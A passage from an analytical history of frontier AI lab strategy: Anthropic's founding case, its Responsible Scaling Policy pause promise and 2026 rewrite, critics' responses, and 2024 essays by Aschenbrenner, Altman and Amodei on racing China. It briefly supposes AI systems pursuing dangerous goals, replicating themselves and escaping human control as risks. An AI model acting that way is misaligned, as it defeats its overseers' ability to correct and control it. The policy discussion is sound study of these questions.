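OpenAI's founders feared Google in particular, but the people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021 feared a careless way of building AI that any company or government might adopt. In its March 2023 essay *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic wrote that AI races could end in disaster, either because an AI system pursued dangerous goals or because it made an innocent mistake when the stakes were high.

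A lab can overtake Google, but even when a careful lab is ahead, the danger remains if another developer near the frontier cuts corners. Careless developers can improve, though, so a careful lab can do something about the danger besides winning. A lab that warns about careless developers can also become one. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei counted AI companies among the sources of risk.

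### Why a safety lab would build frontier models

The Financial Times reported in May 2021 that Anthropic's split from OpenAI followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Andy Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, a page of public research notes, attributes the report to two people familiar with the split. Anthropic announced $124 million in funding at the same time. Its goal was to make research advances that would let it build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them, so it planned from the start to work on capability as well as safety. The detailed case for doing both dates from 2023 and later, when Anthropic had a product to defend, and may be neater than the founders' reasoning in 2021.

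Anthropic argued that researchers learn about AI safety mostly by training and testing real models, because the range of possible failures is too large to explore by thought alone. It admitted that this did not require frontier models, since small ones might have been good enough. But it thought that large models differ in kind from small ones and sometimes change suddenly as they grow. It expected some problems to appear only near human level, and thought that methods such as debate, in which models argue against each other to help a person judge an answer, could work only on large models. Researchers also need to know how a method's results change with scale, because the models they worry about are future ones. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone has to produce convincing evidence of it, and Anthropic expected that to require large models.

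Anthropic needed evidence because it did not claim to know how hard the safety problem was. If existing techniques are nearly enough, its safety work makes little difference. If the problem is hard but soluble, Anthropic can find and spread safe ways to train powerful models. If nobody can control an AI that is generally more capable than people, Anthropic wrote, its job would be to show this and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could stop developers from building one. The worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist, so Anthropic concluded that it should act as though it might be in the worst case until it had enough evidence otherwise. But in the worst case, Anthropic would have helped to bring dangerous systems closer to learn that nobody should build them. The strategy would then have been worthwhile only if governments and competitors believed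 the warning in time.

Anthropic called this a difficult trade-off. Safety research on strong models could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. As an example of its own restraint, Anthropic cited the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and kept for safety research. It began to deploy Claude once the best public models had nearly caught up. In 2026, Anthropic wrote a rule similar to this approach into its safety policy.

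Governments may also listen to a frontier lab when they would not listen to a small research institute. In December 2023 Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, took part in a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". Kaplan's *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023) opens with Anthropic's reason for existing, which is its belief that AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did. A company that trains frontier models can give legislators evidence about them, but it also has a commercial interest in the rules those legislators write.

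In *Anthropic*, his note on the 2023 essay, Matuschak objected that the company had not discussed anyone's incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. He also objected that it had not explained why other labs would pay attention to its safety work. Anthropic had conceded that working on AI might bias its forecasts of progress, but that concession does not address pressure from its investors and customers. The company tried to limit the harm by generally not publishing research that makes models more capable, but a new competitor with strong models gives other labs a reason to hurry, whatever it publishes.

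### How the race to the top works

Amodei's answer to the question about other labs is the race to the top, which he illustrates with hiring. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, X, and some job candidates choose the company because of it. When one accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few candidates do this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. If they adopt it to stop losing recruits, Anthropic loses its hiring advantage, but X becomes normal across the industry. Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

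The strategy relies on publications as well as recruits. Competitors can use the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public can use its risk analyses to oversee the industry better.

In November 2026 Amodei denied that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". A lab that rushes tries to finish before careless developers do, whereas a lab in a race to the top succeeds when its competitors copy it, even if one of them finishes first. But the race to the top works better from the lead, so a lab following either strategy would try to stay near the front. An outsider could hardly tell which strategy a lab was following until the lab had to choose between being careful and keeping the lead.

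Amodei calls the effect very strong, but the hiring story is his own account, and he names neither the practices nor the companies that copied them. The effect should be greatest for practices that are easy to adopt, visible and attractive to recruits, such as publishing a safety policy. Pausing is visible and might attract some people, but a company that pauses may lose its place at the frontier, and competitors that don't pause gain on it for as long as the pause lasts. Anthropic's promise to pause was therefore a hard test for the race to the top.

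### The promise to pause, 2023–2025

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the American rules for handling dangerous biological materials (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic's examples of a catastrophe were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each level required stricter security and tighter controls on use than the one below.

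Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the model's level. Scaling here means making models more capable through more compute or better algorithms.

The policy also required Anthropic to test a model for dangerous abilities every three months, and whenever its effective compute, which also counts improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold. Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning before the model became dangerous. If a model set off a warning and the safeguards for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and analyse the risk. Training would resume only once the safeguards were in place or the warning proved to be a false alarm. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

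Anthropic had already considered what to do about careless competitors. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", so it left other companies' language models out of the baseline when it judged how much risk its own models added. It wrote in a footnote that other models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". But it might loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, in which a "clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence. A competing company with somewhat weaker safeguards fell far short of that description. Even in such an emergency, Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible.

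The policy bound only Anthropic, but the company hoped that others would follow. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, described the pause as perhaps the most notable part of the RSP and said that the company wanted all frontier developers to adopt similar policies. Anthropic (2026) later explained the plan in more detail. Competitors would introduce similar policies, which would become voluntary standards or inform laws. When one of its models reached a dangerous threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to urge other companies and governments to act as well. It expected that one company would find the safeguards for some of the highest levels difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would by then be helping to coordinate them.

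Part of this worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, including software that blocks content related to chemical and biological weapons, and considered the burden reasonable. California, New York and the European Union then began to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The research institute GovAI agrees in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for these rules.

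This is better evidence for the race to the top than the hiring story, because outsiders can check it. But as Anthropic describes the new laws, they require companies to write and publish a framework, which is the easy part of the RSP. A company can comply without promising to stop.

Anthropic kept the promise in its policy through several revisions. The March 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

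### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gave competition as the reason. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

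In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. An appendix about competitors contains what remains of its promise to delay.

The main commitment there applies when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. For now, a model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In that case, Anthropic would require a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk and would "delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this", but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

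If every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to delay until its own measures are at least as good. If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

| If Anthropic's safeguards are not good enough and... | 2023 policy | February 2026 policy |
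|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until they are | Delay until the safety argument is strong or the lead is gone |
| all close competitors have strong safeguards | Pause until they are | Delay until Anthropic at least matches those competitors |
| a close competitor is careless | Pause until they are, except in an extreme emergency | No promise to delay |

Anthropic had worried about careless competitors from the beginning, but it no longer promises to wait when it faces one. Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant, and the policy does not give a number of months. A company that stops only while it is well ahead cannot promise to stop for longer than its rivals would need to catch up. That might be very little time in a close race, and the promise does not apply at all if two labs are level. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause has the same gap.

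Anthropic did take on new duties. It now has to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a list of safety goals on which it grades its own progress. The new policy also allows Anthropic to justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway, an argument the 2023 policy had ruled out. If Anthropic uses this argument, it has to explain it publicly, including what it knows about those companies' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep Anthropic to its mission, must approve the decision.

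Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### One rival and two opposite conclusions

The existence of less careful developers was a reason for Anthropic to make binding commitments in 2023, since a leading lab's example might persuade those developers to do the same, and a reason to release itself from commitments in 2026. Because the same fact was used to support opposite decisions, critics may fairly wonder whether it would have been used to support anything Anthropic wanted to do.

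The timing makes this worse, because Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause before reaching the levels at which it expected competitors to be close and pausing to be expensive. The promise has to hold under those conditions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who described the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them, and a promise to pause is useful for the same reason.

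In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI labs worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. The objection is damaging because the race to the top depends on imitation, and competitors can copy a weaker policy as easily as a stronger one. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, from the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development and so give developers a reason to loosen them further.

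Anthropic replied that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Evidence like this was too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act. The American government had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

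Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

The two decisions are consistent if Anthropic's aim was always to lower the total risk from AI. A promise can be worth making while there is a good chance that others will follow, and worth dropping once they have not. Anthropic also explained the change openly, before the old policy required it to pause. But some of its reasons support the change better than others. When it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, so ambiguity alone did not make the old rule unworkable. It had also foreseen from the start that it might be unable to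 meet the highest levels alone, and the 2023 policy prescribed a pause in that case. The main difference was that Anthropic's expectations of help from governments and competitors had changed. The promise had always depended on that help, but Anthropic had written it as though it did not, so employees and legislators who relied on the text had less protection than they thought.

The argument that a lone pause would make the world less safe also depends on Anthropic's presence at the frontier removing more danger than it adds. If competitors are hurrying partly because of Anthropic, a pause would take some pressure off them. It would also be the strongest evidence Anthropic could offer of how seriously it took the danger.

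Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, told Axios in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that the companies were at fault for the race because they had stalled broad regulation for years. Had they pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, he argued, the race might not have escalated. Anthropic can answer that it championed transparency laws, but a law requiring every lab to pause under the conditions of the 2023 policy would have dealt with the problem Anthropic later gave as its reason for dropping the promise. By the autumn of 2026, Amodei was proposing legislation to slow all the frontier labs together.

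Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, has a different complaint. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says that Anthropic has focused since its first safety policy on possible catastrophes and neglected the harm that present systems do, such as ordinary chatbot errors. She sees the rewrite of that policy as the loss of a "veneer of safety" that the company had used for marketing. The promise to pause never covered those harms, so restoring it would not satisfy her.

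### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories write that Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that does the work of building better AI, could concentrate power and escape human control, yet "races to build it first". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its attempt to "amass power in the name of the greater good". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a record, and that the statement had over 1,000 signatures six days after publication.

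The signatories agree on little else. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as well as Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some, including a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company, have a commercial interest in Anthropic's reputation, but that cannot explain why dozens of professors of mathematics, law and philosophy signed.

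The organisers' stated reasons, which Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'*, are that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it weakened the RSP in February by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Anthropic's leaders have conceded much of the basis for the complaint about self-improvement. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had begun to help build its successors across the industry, "including at Anthropic", and that developers should pursue this very carefully, "if at all". He would dispute the word "races". The organisers are also right that the February rewrite removed the unilateral pause, but the statement's phrase "quietly weakened" is unfair, because Anthropic published the new text and a long explanation on the day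 it took effect. The lobbying charge is harder to assess. Anthropic could have supported transparency laws in general and still worked to soften particular bills, so judging the charge depends on what it asked for in each one.

In the introduction to its statement, the coalition describes Anthropic and its competitors as all racing to build superintelligence. It does not claim that Anthropic is more dangerous than the others, but singles it out for using a reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) also focuses on the gap between the company's branding and its conduct. Anthropic could therefore accept many of the facts and still reply that the frontier would be worse without it. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, objects to this reasoning. Constantin quotes him as saying that the signatories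 all recognise the danger of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

Amodei's essay from the same month addresses these charges, though he may not have had the statement in mind. He writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and that despite many mistakes its record supports the strategy. He also points to the outside evaluators whom Anthropic has let into the company. He says he believes AI can be built safely, and that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". That promise takes effect only if Anthropic's leaders change their minds about safety, whereas under the 2023 policy a warning from a test was enough to halt training.

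## The 2024 essays that named authoritarian states

In July and October 2024, Altman and Amodei each published an essay arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) had made a longer and more alarming version of the argument in June. Aschenbrenner had been a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. According to Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him that April after he raised security concerns, and he later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion. He wrote that the essay drew on public information, his own ideas and San Francisco gossip, so it is not evidence of what OpenAI's leaders thought.

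### Aschenbrenner on why months could matter

Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies could then run hundreds of millions of copies and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. In this "intelligence explosion", AI would quickly go from roughly human level to far beyond it. A country that used such systems to develop weapons could advance its military technology by decades within a few years.

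In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he illustrated such a gap with the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq, which then had the world's fourth-largest army. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He argued that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion was fast. In his view, the country in the lead might even be able to disarm a nuclear power by tracking its submarines, sabotaging its missiles with tiny drones and shooting down any it still managed to launch.

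Each step is open to doubt, especially the last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks nuclear states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. It also cites analysts who expect spies to wipe out any advantage before long. Aschenbrenner accepted that practical obstacles might slow things down, but he thought a billion superintelligent scientists would still outclass existing armies within years.

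He rated China's models as comparable at best to those of second-tier American labs, but thought China could catch up once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI". It could already make chips that he estimated cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. In ten years it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States had in total, so he thought it might be able to build bigger data centres, and it could steal whatever else it needed.

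His case for lab security follows from this. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file has the model. *Lock Down the Labs* argued that protecting the labs' unpublished methods was even more urgent, because the labs were then inventing the methods for AGI and an employee could explain many of them in a short conversation. He estimated that export controls might triple China's computing costs, whereas stealing the methods could be worth as much to China as having ten to a hundred times more compute. He thought the United States would keep most of its advantage if tighter security slowed every American lab by a tenth. But a lab that accepted the delay alone would fall behind its American competitors, so he did not expect the labs to do enough by themselves.

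The essay's argument for securing model weights depends less on a race with China than its other arguments do. A lab that worried only about terrorists, or about losing control of its own model, would also want to keep the weights from leaking.

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a long lead partly for safety. He thought a careful developer might have to stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. The United States could do that with a two-year lead and still be well ahead, but with a two-month lead it would finish the pause in second place, so it would probably not pause at all. He dismissed the idea of using a treaty to get the same time. Cold War arms control was stable, he argued, because each side kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead on superintelligence is decisive, he thought, a country that secretly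 broke an agreement could win everything.

He concluded that the government would have to take charge. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the American government would be running some form of AGI programme by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, and work with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He argued that private companies cannot keep out a determined state's spies, that competing labs cannot easily agree to use their lead to work on safety, and that a "random CEO" should not command the most powerful weapon in the world. He trusted courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders more than the boards of AI companies.

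But he also warned that a dictator with a robotic army would no longer have to fear a coup, because the robots would obey perfectly. An American president with such an army would not have to fear disobedient officers either. The safeguard he relied on would therefore be weakest once the project succeeded, unless Congress and the courts had gained some control over the machines first.

### Altman's two futures

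Altman's op-ed *Who will control the future of AI?* appeared in the Washington Post on 25 July. Ma (2024) noted in *Sam Altman issues call to arms* that OpenAI had announced weeks earlier that Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, would join its board's safety and security committee. Altman wrote that "there is no third option" besides the two possible worlds he described. In one, the United States and its allies develop AI that spreads its benefits and is open to others. In the other, "nations or movements that don't share our values" use AI to strengthen and extend their power.

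Altman named Russia and China. Vladimir Putin had said that whoever won the AI race would rule the world, and China aimed to lead in AI by 2030. If such governments took the lead, he expected them to make companies hand over user data, spy on their citizens and build new cyberweapons. These harms are serious but fall far short of the world conquest that Aschenbrenner feared. The op-ed does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and it compares AI to electricity and the internet. Many countries shared in those technologies and no single country controlled them, which makes it harder to see why AI would allow only two futures.

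Altman asked for four things:

- better security at AI companies, developed with the government, to protect model weights and training data;
- many more data centres and power plants, built by public and private partners, and investment in skilled people;
- a clear policy on export controls, foreign investment and which chips, code and data may go abroad;
- new international arrangements to set norms for AI, with a role for poorer countries and a continuing dialogue with China.

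For the last of these he offered several models. One was an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which he had proposed in 2023. Another was a network of national AI safety institutes, with a fund to help countries that followed "democratic AI protocols" buy computing capacity. The third was ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses, which the American government set up and later stopped overseeing.

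The op-ed still recommends the dialogue and safety norms that Altman called for in 2023, but it drops the licences he had asked the Senate for and presents foreign governments, instead of the AI industry, as the danger. In *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, GZERO Media detected an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. The new proposals suited OpenAI's business, since it needed data centres and electricity and wanted to know where it could build. That does not make them bad policies, and a company that expected China to catch up would want most of them. But someone who accepted the argument about China could also have asked for licences at home.

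Altman's claim that there is no third option is wrong if it is about strategy. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) sets out six archetypal strategies for the United States. Frelinger and Mueller propose making the country resilient whatever course AI takes, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. Altman could answer that he meant there are only two possible outcomes, however many strategies there are, but other outcomes are possible too. Several powers might have comparable AI and deter one another, or one company might end up with most of the control, as OpenAI's founders had feared Google would. People might also lose control of AI altogether, in which case it would matter little whose values its developers held.

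Altman has nevertheless kept the framing. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* reports that he has used it before Congress since 2024.

### Amodei's entente

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is mostly about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and work if its dangers were under control. The argument about authoritarian states takes up part of one section. Amodei saw no reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, and some reason to fear it would favour authoritarian states, because it improves propaganda and surveillance. He therefore thought it very important for democracies to have the advantage when powerful AI arrives.

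His "current guess" at how to achieve this was an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming RAND paper. It works as follows:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply chain, scales up AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
2. This gives the coalition a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one".
3. It uses the advantage to achieve "robust military superiority", which is the stick.
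4. It offers a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy, which is the carrot. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
5. As others join, the worst adversaries become isolated, until they do better by giving up the competition and taking the same bargain.

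He wrote that if it worked, the result could be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

The offer is the most distinctive part of the plan because it gives countries outside the coalition a reason to want the plan to succeed. For a poor country with no hope of building powerful AI, cheap access to new medicines could be a very good deal. The offer is much less attractive to the Chinese government, because Amodei also hoped that democracies would provide information and AI services that autocracies could not block, including an AI in everyone's pocket that would help dissidents organise against dictators. Aschenbrenner's version of the bargain would guarantee China noninterference in its affairs, whereas Amodei's would require its rulers to give up technology that might protect them and accept a world designed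 to weaken their hold on power.

The essay also leaves some doubt about how decisive a lead would be. Amodei argued that experiments, factories and human institutions limit what intelligence can do, and that AI's self-improvement would have a smaller effect than many people imagine. If so, followers would have more time to catch up than Aschenbrenner thought, and military superiority would take longer to build. That may be why Amodei said only that democracies "may be able" to turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

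A year earlier, Anthropic's first safety policy had treated a reckless rogue state as an extreme emergency. Amodei now treated competition with hostile states as the normal situation and recommended "scaling quickly" as part of the response. Anthropic's promise to pause was still in force, but he did not explain how the coalition should proceed if one of its leading labs had to stop.

| | Aschenbrenner | Altman | Amodei |
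|---|---|---|---|
| Who is feared | The Chinese Communist Party, and rogue states that steal models | China, Russia and "movements" with other values | An authoritarian bloc |
| What winning means | A lead of about two years on superintelligence | AI built by democracies spreads and sets the norms | Military superiority, then a coalition that most countries join |
| What the lead is for | Time for safety work, then a deal from strength | Economic growth, new allies and the export of values | Military and political advantage |
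| What rivals are offered | Noninterference and shared benefits | Dialogue about norms | Shared benefits if they stop competing |
| Role of the AI companies | They merge into a government project | They build, with government help | They cooperate closely with governments |

Only Aschenbrenner described in any detail how a lead would make AI safer. Altman wrote that minimising AI's risks depended on the democratic vision winning, but did not explain how a lead would reduce them. Amodei had set most risks aside to write about benefits, so his silence is weaker evidence of his priorities. Still, Altman's and Amodei's essays contain much more about how to get ahead than about when to slow down. Aschenbrenner's premises, if they are right, also imply that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic should be in charge of AGI. Of the three conclusions about the role of companies, his was the least convenient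 for OpenAI, his former employer.

Current Affairs, an American magazine, complained in 2026 that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm an American government that had just invaded a country. Amodei can reply that he never treated democracies as faultless, because in 2024 he described the struggle between democracy and autocracy within each country as a separate problem. But his plan calls for the coalition to gain military superiority whether or not its members have solved that problem.

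### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less safe, and that state's response then threatens the first. All three essays present an American lead as protection. The Chinese government would have reason to see that lead as preparation for an attack, particularly after reading that it might allow the United States to destroy China's nuclear deterrent.

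*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites all three essays and uses their own assumptions to argue against them. It grants that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. A state that expected to lose the race would then have good reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with conventional weapons or hacking in the hope of keeping the war limited. The leader could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals thought they might still win. Rivals would think they might still win only if the race were close, and in a close race the leader has no time to spend on safety.

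They also argue that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if its abilities grow extremely fast, and that this is when developers are most likely to lose control of it. They add that a system able to overpower foreign armies would give whoever controlled it enormous power at home, which might end the democracy the project was meant to defend.

Aschenbrenner warned that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous", and proposed offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. But that is when a first strike would be most tempting, so the offer would have to be timed very well. China would also have to believe a promise of noninterference from a country that could soon break it with little consequence. An earlier offer would be more credible, because each side would still have something to bargain with.

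Whether an earlier agreement is possible depends partly on what the two countries want. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country would rather race alone than have both hold back. Katzke and Futerman think the countries are in a "trust dilemma", in which both like mutual restraint best and race only if they expect the other to. Someone who expects the winner to keep control of its AI, avoid a war and remain a democracy will rank winning above mutual restraint, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but that likelihood strongly affects which game the countries are playing.

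Even in a trust dilemma, each side has to be able to check on the other. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. But the labs in this history sell the same models they are trying to turn into AGI. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, point out that inspectors cannot count AI the way they count missiles. Aschenbrenner's worry about secret cheating is therefore serious, though it is a reason to work on verification as well as to race.

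In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark similarly argued that the entente strategy was against America's own security interests, regardless of its ethics. He reported that some of its supporters privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China". Chinese officials might well see the strategy the same way.

### Did the essays help to create the race?

The introduction to *Situational Awareness* says that "the AGI race has begun". Yet in the chapter on security, Aschenbrenner called it a "saving grace" that the Chinese Communist Party was probably not yet fully convinced of AGI's importance. Publishing a long essay on how superintelligence could defeat China risked losing that advantage. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the essay "performative", meaning that it helps to bring about the dangerous world it claims only to describe. The post draws on Nathan Sears,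 who argued that governments in the twentieth century repeatedly failed to remove threats to all of humanity because they treated them as matters of national defence.

Some evidence suggests that the essay influenced Washington. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years and that Aschenbrenner's essay brought it into the mainstream. This does not show that the essay prompted the commission's recommendation, especially since Altman had been drawing the Manhattan Project comparison for officials since 2017. Katzke and Futerman judged at the end of 2024 that the case for racing to superintelligence was gaining influence but had not yet changed American military or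 industrial policy much.

Aschenbrenner's defence is that AI progress would have alerted both governments anyway. Officials in Beijing would have noticed without the essays once companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars and AI was writing software. That is plausible, and it would mean the essays at most made the race start earlier. But he also wanted the United States to have a two-year lead, so by his own reasoning it mattered a lot when China began to compete in earnest.

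In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues found that the idea of a race had taken hold in the United States, where President Trump was declaring that whoever wins AI wins, but they judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, the essays had not provoked the Chinese effort that critics feared, and the United States was preparing to beat a rival that had not yet entered the race Aschenbrenner described.

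## What each lab asked Washington for in 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a downloadable model that works through problems step by step before answering. It came close to the best American models on some tasks, and DeepSeek reported spending only about $6 million to train the model it was built on. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. By mid-March, OpenAI and Anthropic had each sent the White House a plan for staying ahead of China, and both cited R1, but for different purposes.

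### Amodei on DeepSeek

Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that export controls mattered more after the release of R1. The model had seemed to weaken the case for them, because a Chinese lab had done so well despite the controls.

Amodei began with the $6 million, which covered one training run of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered better, nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also weaker than the American models, which he counted as another factor of two in cost, so a training cost eight times lower than theirs would have been normal. By that reckoning, DeepSeek was on trend at best. The company itself was expensive to run. It reportedly owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips,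 worth about $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that the big American labs had only two or three times as many.

He argued that labs don't buy fewer chips when training gets cheaper, because they spend the savings on smarter models. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to build. He expected American companies to have those chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China couldn't get them, the world would be "unipolar" at least for a time, and the United States and its allies might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI.

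Amodei said only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China. He argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of chips but would struggle to hide $100 billion worth. He also wanted to ban sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that American rules still allowed.

Amodei's argument requires a group of countries, though not Anthropic itself, to come first, whereas Anthropic's original case for building frontier models did not require anyone to. The least supported step is his claim that China would probably gain from parity, for which he offered little beyond China's industrial base and its ability to direct resources. He described DeepSeek's staff as "smart, curious researchers" and objected instead to the government they had to answer to.

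### Two submissions to the White House

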